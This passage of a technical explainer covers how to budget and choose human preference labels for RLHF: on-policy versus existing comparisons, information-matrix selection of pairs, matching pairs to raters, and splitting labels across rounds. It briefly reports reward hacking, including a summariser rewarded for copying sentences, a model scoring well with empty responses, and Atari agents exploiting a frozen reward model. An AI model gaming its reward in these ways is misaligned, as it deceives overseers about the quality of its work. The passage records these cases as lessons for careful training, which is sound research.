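The tenfold result doesn't show that the example team's 10,000 new labels would match its 100,000 old ones. The projected advantage grows with the number of labels, so it would probably be smaller at 10,000. The online procedures also updated the models after every 64 labels, which would mean 156 updates on the team's budget, while a vendor usually delivers labels in weekly batches. Even one round of the periodic procedure used more than twice the team's budget. On the other hand, the experiment's offline labels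 compared responses from the model the researchers were about to train, while the team's old labels come from an earlier model and may be less useful. None of the procedures in the experiment had an existing dataset to build on.

### When other models' responses help more

On-policy comparisons can also be the worse choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested them against pairs of existing responses from various other models. They trained five models with DPO for two rounds, using one kind of pair in each round. The existing pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 comparisons. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, so the labelling standard was the same.

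The table shows length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, against GPT-4's answers on a benchmark of 805 prompts. "Existing" means UltraFeedback responses, and "own" means responses from the model being trained.

| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Existing | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
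| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Existing, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then existing | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 had already been through preference training, and in the first round its own responses helped it about three times as much as existing ones. Zephyr had not, and existing responses helped it more than twice as much as its own. But once Zephyr had trained on existing responses, its own helped far more than before, adding 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 from a second round of existing responses. The other three models did better with existing responses from every starting point, although many of those differences are small. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

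Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the first stage, the model rarely writes good responses, so comparing two of its own teaches it little about what a good one looks like, and it learns more from varied responses by other models. In the second stage, it can already write good responses and benefits from comparisons that help it choose among them.

They tested the explanation on Zephyr with a third dataset, in which Llama-3 wrote both responses in each pair. These pairs were higher in quality than the existing ones but less varied, and they were not on-policy for Zephyr. At the start, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 from the existing pairs. After a round of training on existing pairs, they added 8.6 points, almost three times the gain from more existing pairs. Zephyr's own responses added more at that stage, 12.5 points, but without the adjustment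 for length the final win rates were almost identical, at 37.0 per cent for Llama-3's responses and 36.9 per cent for Zephyr's. Quality may therefore account for much of the benefit of on-policy data in the second stage.

Differences in the starting models and data may explain why this result differs from Tang and colleagues'. They had trained their starting model to imitate the responses in the offline dataset, so those responses were already close to what it would write. UltraFeedback's responses came from several other models, some probably much better than Zephyr, and gave Zephyr examples it was unlikely to produce. DeepMind's Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have started in or near the second stage.

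To identify the stage, Sun and colleagues compare the current model's responses with existing ones. For each of 2,000 prompts, they take two responses from each source and have the preference model judge all four pairings. If the current model wins more than half the comparisons, they recommend using its own responses for the next round of training. At the start, Llama-3 won 62 per cent, Zephyr 40 per cent and Phi-2 23 per cent. After training on existing pairs, Zephyr won 66 per cent. The rule identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models at three starting points each. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. It won 58 per cent of the comparisons, but training next on the existing pairs added 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for training on its own responses again.

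The example team can run the same test by having the current policy answer some of the old prompts and asking raters to compare the new answers with the old ones. With one comparison for each of 400 prompts, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a win rate of 60 per cent would be clear evidence that raters prefer the current policy's answers. An AI judge could make the comparisons more cheaply if it agrees with the raters reasonably well. The team's current model has probably improved on the earlier one, which would favour buying on-policy comparisons. If the team is starting from a new base model with little training, it might do better to train on the old comparisons first and buy new labels later.

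The test applies most directly to DPO, where old pairs train the policy itself. A team with a separate reward model can train that model on old comparisons and the policy on new responses, so it doesn't face the same choice. The rule also doesn't guarantee that training will go well. With another loss function, SLiC-HF, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent when it trained on its own responses after the existing ones, even though it had won 66 per cent of the comparisons.

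### When a mixture beats either kind alone

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically when old comparisons reduce the number of new ones a team needs. It analyses an algorithm called HPO, which is unrelated to the similarly named HyPO. At each step, the current policy and a second policy based on earlier versions each write a response to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between the two responses. The algorithm then draws a fixed number of old comparisons at random and updates the policy on these and all the new ones. An extra term in the loss encourages the policy to try responses unlike those it has already sampled.

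Their clearest result is for a simplified problem in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, such as length or politeness. With *T* new labels and no old data, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than roughly √(*d*²/*T*) on every such problem. Old labels alone have a limit of the same form, with the number of old labels in place of *T*. HPO's error is at most about

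√(*d* × *d*ₕ / *T*)

where *d*ₕ is the number of features, or combinations of features, that the old comparisons cover poorly. If there are 100 features and the old data leave 25 uncovered, HPO needs about a quarter as many new labels as it would without the old data. If the old data leave all 100 uncovered, they save nothing.

Coverage here depends on how the two responses in each pair differ. If every old comparison is between two short answers, no number of them can show when a longer answer is better. But they may still show that raters prefer correct arithmetic, and the algorithm can then use its new labels to learn about length. Even a comparison between two bad answers can reveal how much weight raters give a feature.

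The guarantee requires that the set of possible policies includes the best one, that no policy's probabilities differ too much from the reference model's, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The same reward function must explain the old and new choices, so the result doesn't cover a change in raters' instructions. The full formula includes a factor of *R* exp(2*R*), where *R* is the range of possible rewards. If *R* is 5, that factor is about 110,000, which makes the formula useless for setting a budget. Bose and colleagues tested HPO only on an artificial problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features. HPO started with 500 old comparisons and came closer to the best policy than purely online or offline methods given the same total number of comparisons.

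An earlier result appears to contradict this. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, study a learner that can either follow an existing reference policy and learn from what happens or explore for itself. Their problem has *S* possible situations, *A* actions in each and *H* steps per attempt. Coverage is measured by *C*\*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the reference policy reach the same situation and take the same action. To come within ε of the best policy, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the learner needs about

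- *H*³*SC*\*/ε² attempts if it only follows the reference policy
- *H*³*SA*/ε² attempts if it only explores

They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about *H*³*S*/ε² times the smaller of *C*\* and *A*, so mixing the two approaches can't do substantially better than choosing the right one. With ten actions, the learner should follow the reference policy if *C*\* is 3 and ignore it if *C*\* is 30.

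The result counts attempts with the reference policy toward the total number of samples, whereas the example team has already paid for its old comparisons. It also describes coverage by a single worst-case number, which doesn't show whether old data cover some parts of a problem well and others badly. Xie and colleagues show that a mixture can beat both pure strategies when the reference policy has good coverage only for the first part of each attempt. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) proves that combining the two kinds of data can reduce the total number of samples needed when the old data cover only part of what a good policy does. Both papers study general reinforcement learning, where the learner observes numerical rewards rather than choices between responses.

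These results give a team little reason to use the same ratio of old to new labels for every topic, because new labels add little on topics the old labels already cover well, and the old labels help little on topics they don't cover.

Old data can help even more if they come from an expert. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) first train a policy to imitate expert demonstrations. They then use new comparisons to improve it, but consider only policies close to the original. The size of this region shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves it. For a fixed number of new comparisons, the guaranteed upper bound on lost reward falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

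That guarantee depends on the expert already behaving optimally, and the researchers tested the method on control tasks, not language models. The example team might be able to use a large collection of excellent human-written answers in a similar way, but it can't use its 100,000 old comparisons like this, because even the preferred responses may be poor.

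## Choosing which new comparisons to pay for

If new labels help most where old ones are scarce, the team should choose which comparisons to label instead of taking whatever pairs come up. *Active selection* means labelling the comparisons from which the team expects to learn most. It is possible because candidate pairs are much cheaper than labels. If the example team's policy writes eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, each prompt yields 28 possible pairs, and the team has 560,000 candidates for its 10,000 labels. The team can rank them using optimal experimental design, but experimental results are mixed on whether such rankings beat picking pairs at random.

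### The information matrix

As in Bose and colleagues' analysis, a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the team wants to learn the weights. For language models, the features are usually numbers from the model's last hidden layer. A rater's choice depends only on the differences between the two responses' features, which form a vector *z*. If the features are length and arithmetic correctness, and two responses differ only by one unit of length, *z* is (1, 0).

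The *information matrix* is a sum over all labelled comparisons:

*M* = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) *zz*ᵀ

Here *p* is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice. The outer product *zz*ᵀ is a table of the products of every two entries of *z*. For *z* = (1, 0), the table has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The inverse of *M* approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so more information makes the estimates more precise.

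To compare two possible purchases, the team has to reduce each matrix to a single number. A *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant. If the matrix has zeros off its diagonal, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, so doubling the smallest entry helps as much as doubling the largest. In general, the plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a larger determinant gives it a smaller volume.

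The determinant is zero when the data can't separate two traits. Suppose every comparison sets a long answer with correct arithmetic against a short answer with an error. Then *z* is always (1, 1), all four entries of the matrix are equal, and the determinant stays at zero however many labels the team buys. The team can't tell from these labels whether raters are rewarding length, accuracy or both.

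### Starting from the old labels

Adding a candidate comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + *p*(1 − *p*) *z*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*z*

so the second term can serve as the candidate's score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this shortcut. At each step, their algorithm picks the highest-scoring comparison, gets its label, adds it to the matrix and estimates the weights again. A team with an old dataset can start with the matrix of its old comparisons. New comparisons then score highest where the old ones leave the weights uncertain.

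Suppose the responses differ only in length in 99,000 of the example team's old pairs and only in arithmetic in the other 1,000. In every pair, the difference is one unit and *p* is near one half. Each pair adds about 0.25 to the matrix entry for its trait, so the entries are about 24,750 for length, 250 for arithmetic and zero elsewhere. Another length comparison scores 0.25/24,750, or about 0.00001. Another arithmetic comparison scores 0.25/250, or 0.001, so it adds about 99 times as much information.

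The table shows the standard errors of the two weights after three possible purchases.

| New labels | Length comparisons in total | Arithmetic comparisons in total | Standard error, length | Standard error, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,000 | 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 in the old proportions | 108,900 | 1,100 | 0.0061 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 on arithmetic only | 99,000 | 11,000 | 0.0064 | 0.019 |

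If the team picked new pairs at random, in the same proportions as the old ones, it would need about 1 million labels to match the last row's precision on arithmetic. With a D-optimal purchase, the team would spend the whole budget on arithmetic, because arithmetic would not catch up with the other trait until each had 99,000 comparisons.

This calculation counts every old label as if it were new. Discounting all the old labels equally leaves the ratio at 99, but discounting each trait's labels separately can reverse the decision. If raters' taste for length has changed so much that the 99,000 length comparisons are worth only 100 new labels, while the arithmetic comparisons are still good, the next length label adds ten times as much information as the next arithmetic label. The team should therefore audit the old data before it builds the matrix.

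If the old pairs never differ in some trait, that trait's entry in the matrix is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix at the start of their algorithm. If that adds 0.25 to the missing trait's entry, the first comparison on the trait doubles the determinant. But the method can only find gaps among the features it has. If no feature reflects whether an answer is polite, the team can't learn from the scores that it needs to buy comparisons of politeness.

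A team that buys labels in batches may pay for near-copies of one good comparison. Buying a candidate with score *s* lowers the score of an identical candidate to *s*/(1 + *s*). A score of 10 falls to 0.9, while a score of 0.001 hardly changes, so duplicates waste the most money on the traits with the least data. The score doesn't depend on which response wins, so the team can add each chosen pair to the matrix before choosing the next, without waiting for the rater. Liu and colleagues' batch version skips this step and takes the top-scoring pairs together.

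### Designs fixed before any labels arrive

A candidate's score includes *p*, which depends on the weights the team is trying to learn. If the team leaves out *p*(1 − *p*), the matrix depends only on the features, and the team can plan the whole purchase before any rater starts. The plan assigns each comparison a share of the labels, such as 3 per cent for one and none for another.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, do this for questions with two or more answers, with a method called Dope. They extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, which shows that D-optimal shares also minimise the variance of the least certain prediction among the candidates. In one of their examples, raters score every answer, and only one question has an answer that reveals a certain feature. With 1,000 questions, uniform sampling gives that question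 0.1 per cent of the budget, while the D-optimal design gives it half. For the example team, that would mean asking about a single question 5,000 times, which is sensible only if the feature matters and the linear model of rewards is almost exactly right.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) presents ODPO, which also plans the full batch in advance because waiting for each label before choosing the next pair is impractical. It measures error as the largest reward lost on any prompt when the learned model picks the response. Scheid and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case error is close to the lowest possible. They also point out that comparing the two best responses to a prompt can be a poor use of a label, because if their features are similar, *z* is close to zero and the label gives almost no information about the weights. A comparison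 with a worse but different response can be more informative.

Because these methods ignore *p*, they treat an even pair the same as a predictable one when the feature differences are equally large. Liu and colleagues argue that such designs are therefore not guaranteed to be optimal. The example team already has a reward model that can estimate *p*, so if the audit found the model well calibrated, the team has little reason to leave *p* out.

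*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies a batch design to general reinforcement learning, where the learner must produce behaviours before they can be compared. The algorithm gathers many pairs of behaviours with randomly varied reward weights, then picks the most informative pairs for people to judge in parallel.

### Matching comparisons to raters

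Liu and colleagues choose the rater along with the comparison. They assign each rater a consistency β for each topic. The probability *p* that the rater chooses the better response is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses. The information from a label becomes β²*p*(1 − *p*)*zz*ᵀ.

A more consistent rater provides more information on close pairs but can provide less on clear ones. On a close pair with a gap of 0.5, a rater with a β of 2 provides 3.3 times as much information as a rater with a β of 1. On a clear pair with a gap of 3, the more consistent rater provides only about a fifth as much, because they pick the better response 99.8 per cent of the time and the label is almost certain in advance. The other rater gets it wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the frequency of those mistakes helps to show how large the gap is. The example team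 should therefore send its close pairs to its most consistent raters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people from other fields, as well as lawyers, should judge answers to legal questions. This goes further than their model supports, because the model assumes that all raters share the same underlying taste and differ only in random error. People without legal training may consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, and choosing them more often would then add bias. The theory also assumes that each rater's consistency is known, but a real team would have to estimate it from past labels.

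### Learning which response wins

D-optimal designs aim to learn every weight in a reward model precisely. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the model only needs to predict the right winner, and that this can take far fewer labels.

Zhao and Jun score each pair by the half-width of the confidence interval for its reward gap minus the size of the estimated gap. Their greedy method labels the pair with the highest score. Suppose the estimated gap is 2 for one pair, with an interval of 1.5 either way, and 0.1 for another, with an interval of 0.5 either way. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second scores 0.4, so the method labels the second. The first pair's winner is already clear because its interval lies entirely above zero, while the second pair's interval includes zero, so its winner is still uncertain. A method based only on uncertainty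 would choose the first pair because its interval is wider.

They prove that the greedy method can need far fewer labels. For example, suppose 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed to settle a pair is one divided by the square of its gap, so the close pair needs 100 and each of the others needs one. A method that spreads its labels almost evenly has to give 100 to every pair, or 10,000 in all. The greedy method needs only about 200 because it stops labelling each pair once it is settled.

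Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's recorded human comparisons, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. It predicted held-out choices more accurately than random sampling and four other methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps started slowly and nearly caught up. They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. The greedy method's picks again scored best under two larger reward models, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some confidence intervals included zero. All these tests trained only the reward model's final layer, using fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter model, so they are weaker evidence about training a whole model.

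The team may not need to predict the winner of every candidate pair, because some pairs resemble nothing the current policy writes. It could instead minimise the average variance of its predicted gaps over pairs drawn from current use. In the two-trait example, if current responses differ in length and arithmetic equally often, the next arithmetic label reduces that average 9,801 times (99²) as much as the next length label. If current responses never differ in arithmetic, the arithmetic label doesn't reduce the average at all, but a team using a D-optimal design would still buy it. A simple way to avoid most such purchases is to draw all the candidates from the current policy's responses to recent prompts.

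### Margins, disagreement and exploration

A reward model with 4,096 features has an information matrix of nearly 17 million entries. A computer can handle that, but the team has to rebuild the matrix whenever it retrains the whole model, because the features change. Many teams use simpler scores instead.

The *margin* is the difference between the two responses' predicted scores, which come from the policy itself in DPO. A small margin means the model predicts a nearly even split. This makes *p*(1 − *p*) large, but choosing pairs by margin alone ignores *z*, so two almost identical responses can rank at the top. Nearly even pairs also aren't always the most informative. If the reward depends on one feature and the team can choose how far apart the responses are, *p*(1 − *p*)*z*² is largest when the model gives the better response about a 92 per cent chance of winning. Up to that point, a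 larger difference makes the result more predictable but still reveals more about the feature's weight.

A margin near zero can also arise either because the responses are equally good, in which case more labels won't help much, or because the model's prediction is unreliable. Checking whether several reward models disagree helps distinguish the two cases. If four models all predict a probability of 0.5 that the first response is better, they all rate the pair as close. If they predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is the same, but a label would show which of them are wrong. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs by this kind of disagreement in their tenfold result, although other changes produced part of the gain.

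Selection can only choose among responses the policy has written. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use past comparisons to change what the policy writes. Their method, DEPO, builds a matrix *V* from the feature differences in earlier pairs and adds a training bonus proportional to √(*z*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*z*). The bonus is largest for kinds of difference that past comparisons cover poorly. They report better results than earlier exploration methods on several benchmarks. A team with no long answers in its old data could use such a bonus to get more of them, though some labels would go to unfamiliar responses that turn out to be bad.

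### Why the experiments disagree

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that training on the smallest-margin pairs gave better policies than training on random pairs, and that training on the largest-margin pairs gave worse ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 10,000 existing comparisons, had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and used the preference model PairRM to label the selected pairs. The result held both for choosing a pair within each prompt and for choosing which prompts' pairs to label.

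More labels could even lower the policy's win rate, as happened when the researchers added the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 with the smallest. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins kept improving the policy, while choosing pairs at random helped at first and then made it worse. However, PairRM gives a definite answer no matter how close the responses are. People would disagree more about close pairs and might take longer to judge them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't count this extra difficulty as a cost.

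The reverse rule worked in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, 30 open models each wrote a response, and the researchers compared ways of choosing two responses to give an AI judge. They tested each dataset by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO. Differences below about 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models could be noise.

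| Way of choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model against a 0.6-billion one (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

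DPO trained a better policy on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone worked worse than choosing at random for DPO and about the same for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that methods that seek out good or uncertain responses often compare two strong answers, which gives DPO a weak and noisy signal.

For a team that pays people for labels, the most important row of the table is the last one, DeltaQwen. It uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better, yet it did as well as any method for DPO. Most of the DPO gain therefore seems to come from pairing a strong response with a weak one, and little from learning what the judge prefers. A human label on such a pair would mostly confirm what the team already knows. DeltaQwen's pairs worked poorly for reward models, perhaps because they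 always come from the same two models. For reward models, labelled pairs with large plausible gaps beat random ones by 3 to 6 points.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from selecting pairs by rule rather than at random. The researchers trained four open models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses throughout training. Their rule first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest margins. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels, and each also judged the resulting policies. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and dataset, including all six judged by GPT-5 models, where they led by 3 to 19 points.

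Some of the win rates from weaker judges mean little. In one run with the safety-trained reward model Beaver, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to give empty responses to every sampled prompt, and its win rate still rose above 70 per cent. Oh and colleagues therefore tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When Gemma trained on harmlessness prompts with Beaver, random pairs lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which suggests that one run collapsed. Its accuracy did not fall with selected pairs. But selection did not reliably prevent losses. On general instructions, with a weak reward model as judge, selected pairs lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 9.4 points on average, while random pairs slightly improved it.

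| Study | Candidate pairs | Rule | Source of labels | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight responses from the current policy | Smallest margin | Preference model | Better policies |
| Oh and colleagues | Responses from the current policy | Unpredictable prompts, then largest margin | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | Largest plausible quality gap | AI judge | Much better with DPO, somewhat better reward models |
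| Zhao and Jun | Recorded pairs | Least settled winner | People | More accurate final layer of a reward model |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues tested nearly the opposite of the rule that worked for Yang and colleagues, and both studies suggest that large margins are a poor guide when all the responses come from one policy. In that setting, a large margin mostly reflects the policy's confidence. In Yang and colleagues' data, PairRM's preference matched the policy's on only 61 to 63 per cent of the large-margin pairs. When the responses come from 30 models of very different sizes, a large predicted gap is much more likely to be real.

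But they don't answer the example team's main question. None of them tested choosing comparisons by small margins or by reward model disagreement while using newly hired raters, a large old dataset and a full reward model together. Oh and colleagues also note that they tried only one selection rule, and that models of 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently.

### When selection should pay

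Selection can save the most when informative pairs are rare among the candidates. If 1 per cent of random pairs differ in a trait the team needs to learn about, choosing only those pairs gives it 100 times as many useful labels. If half of them do, selection can at most double the number. The team can check this before paying anyone by scoring all its candidates and comparing the best 10,000 with the average. If the best score only 1.3 times as high, selection could save at most about a quarter of the labels, and random pairs are probably good enough. Oh et al. suspect that random sampling did so well in their experiments because responses from the current policy were already informative.

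Whether careful selection is worth the extra computation also depends on the price of a label. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random pairs. They conclude that a twentyfold increase is hard to justify, which is reasonable when an AI judge supplies labels for a cent or less. The increase is easier to justify for human labels, which cost $1 or more each by Lambert's estimate. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, and each cycle covers a whole batch of pairs.

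Selection also relies on the reward model that the new labels are meant to correct. If the old model is 98 per cent sure of a wrong answer, *p*(1 − *p*) is small and the pair gets a low selection score, so a team that buys labels only for high-scoring pairs may never discover the mistake. Bai and colleagues found such confident mistakes among responses with high reward scores. The example team should therefore choose some pairs at random, and more of them if the audit found the reward model overconfident.

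A small trial can show whether selection works on the team's own data. The team buys 1,000 selected and 1,000 random comparisons from the same candidates, trains a separate reward model on the old data plus each set, and tests both models on the 650 audit pairs. If the models disagree on 15 per cent of those pairs, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about three percentage points either way, so the trial would detect only a large advantage. It wastes little money, though, because all 2,000 labels can go into the final reward model.

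## Dividing the budget between rounds and between models

After choosing which comparisons it wants, the team must decide when to buy them and which models' responses to include. Buying all 10,000 labels at once is simple, but they will all judge responses from the policy as it was before training. Buying in several rounds keeps the labels closer to the current policy and lets the team correct a bad plan, but each round adds its own costs. A team with two candidate checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) must also split each round's labels between them.

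### Starting with a pilot

The number of patients a clinical trial needs depends on things researchers don't know at the start, such as how much outcomes vary. In some adaptive trials, researchers estimate these from the early patients and revise the sample size under a rule they fixed in advance. The early patients still count towards the final result, so this kind of pilot needs few extra patients.

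The example team can do the same when it compares its new policy with the old one. Suppose raters may mark two responses as equally good. The team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gap between the share of prompts the new policy wins and the share it loses, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If *t* is the share of ties, it needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *t*) / 0.05²

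comparisons. Assuming 50 per cent ties, the team plans for 1,570. If a pilot of 500 then finds only 20 per cent ties, the requirement rises to about 2,510, and the team buys another 2,010 comparisons instead of 1,070. The pilot's margin of error on the tie share is 3.5 points, so the revised figure is accurate to within about 110 labels.

The share of ties doesn't show which policy is ahead, so using it to revise the sample size has almost no effect on the false-positive rate. Using the gap between the policies could raise that rate, as repeated testing does.

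Pilots can also expose bad instructions. In Xu and colleagues' method, before people correct any of the AI model's labels, they check less than 0.1 per cent of them, drawn from those that look most reliable. If people often disagree even with these, the written criteria need work. The experiments never found such frequent disagreement, but the check would require fewer than 100 human labels for 100,000 pairs.

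A pilot with human raters also helps the team estimate what share of labels it will have to discard. The estimate will probably be too high for later batches, because raters are still calibrating in the early weeks.

### How many rounds to pay for

Suppose the team can afford 10,000 labels in a single round, and each extra round costs as much as *c* labels. With *R* rounds it can buy 10,000 − *c*(*R* − 1) labels. Suppose also that labels bought in one round at the start lose 40 per cent of their value as the policy moves away from them, and that *R* equal rounds reduce the loss to 40/*R* per cent, because the policy moves less between rounds. The purchase is then worth

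(10,000 − *c*(*R* − 1)) × (1 − 0.4/*R*)

fresh labels. This is largest when *R* is close to √(0.4 × (10,000 + *c*)/*c*). The table uses a price of $5 per label and two possible costs for an extra round.

| Rounds | Labels bought at $2,000 per extra round | Worth in fresh labels | Labels bought at $20,000 per extra round | Worth in fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
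| 2 | 9,600 | 7,680 | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 9,200 | 7,970 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| 4 | 8,800 | 7,920 | None | None |
| 5 | 8,400 | 7,730 | None | None |

If every round needs a new $20,000 contract, the team should buy everything at once. If the same raters continue and an extra round costs only $2,000 in staff time and computing, three rounds are best. The team should therefore try to negotiate one contract that covers several batches.

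All these figures are invented, but the best number of rounds changes slowly. At the lower cost per round, it rises only from two to five as the loss in value of stale labels rises from 10 to 80 per cent. It varies inversely with the square root of the cost per round, so the cost has to fall to about a quarter of its original level before doubling the number of rounds makes sense.

Theory also suggests that a few rounds can be enough. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards but sees the results only at the end of each batch. The number of batches it needs to keep worst-case regret close to the lowest possible grows only as log log *T*, where *T* is the total number of choices. Log log *T* is about 2.2 for 10,000 choices and 2.6 for a million. The formula leaves out a constant, so these values aren't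 batch counts, but a much larger budget still needs few extra batches. The options in this problem never change, however, so the result covers the benefit of adjusting choices but not the benefit of fresher responses.

The same limit applies to an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who spread human corrections over several rounds on a fixed set of pairs. By the fourth round, accuracy was up to 4.2 per cent higher than when people made all the corrections at once. Smaller batches brought no significant further benefit, and the researchers recommend about two batches.

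When responses do change, shorter rounds can help more. According to Asghari and colleagues, the advantage of their periodic procedure over offline training grows as the rounds get shorter, but so does the computation needed to retrain on all the labels each time. With eight equal rounds, the reward models process (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8, or 4.5, times as many labels as they would if all the labels were collected in one round. With 16 rounds, they process 8.5 times as many. The example team would also retrain on its 100,000 old comparisons each time, so five rounds would take nearly five times as much reward-model training as one.

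Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem with continuous updates, but their simulated rater answered immediately and was never careless. Ziegler and colleagues tried continuous collection with real raters and had more trouble. Their system gathered labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so a bug in any part stopped everything. By the time the labelling company identified a careless rater, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's labels.

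Continuous collection appeared to produce better summaries. On two summarisation datasets, raters preferred the resulting model 64 and 65 per cent of the time over one trained on the same number of labels gathered in advance. But the model trained on continuously gathered labels had learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on one dataset and 84 per cent on the other. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The researchers didn't catch this in time, partly because continuous collection made quality control harder. Raters from the same company also judged the final models, so the same shortcut may explain part of the advantage of continuous collection. The researchers concluded that they should collect labels in batches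 in future, which gives time to check each batch before training on it.

### Early labels or late ones

The budget can be split unequally between rounds. Labels bought early improve the reward model for all the training that follows, while later ones compare responses closer to those the final policy will write and can correct faults that appear only after much training.

Ziegler and colleagues put most of their labels early. If *x* is the share of policy training completed, *N*₀ the number of labels before training starts and *N* the total, their schedule requires

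*N*₀ + (*N* − *N*₀)(1 − (1 − *x*)²)

labels by that point. With 2,000 initial labels out of 10,000, the schedule works out as follows.

| Policy training completed | Labels required |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 |
| 25% | 5,500 |
| 50% | 8,000 |
| 75% | 9,500 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

After the initial purchase, labels arrive at twice the average rate, and the rate falls steadily to zero. Training pauses if the raters fall behind. To keep the raters busy, the system always has at least 1,000 requests waiting, so some labels are for a slightly older policy. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time after the same number of new labels. On this schedule, about half of the retraining would take place in the first 30 per cent of the run.

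Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a similar schedule for agents learning video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They bought 500 of 6,800 labels before the main training and then reduced the rate roughly in proportion to 5/(*T* + 5), where *T* is the number of training steps in millions. Over 50 million steps, this schedule puts about 77 per cent of the labels in the first half, close to the 80 per cent in the language-model example. But the final rate is an eleventh of the starting rate, so some labels remain for faults that appear late, such as the loopholes agents exploited when the reward model was frozen.

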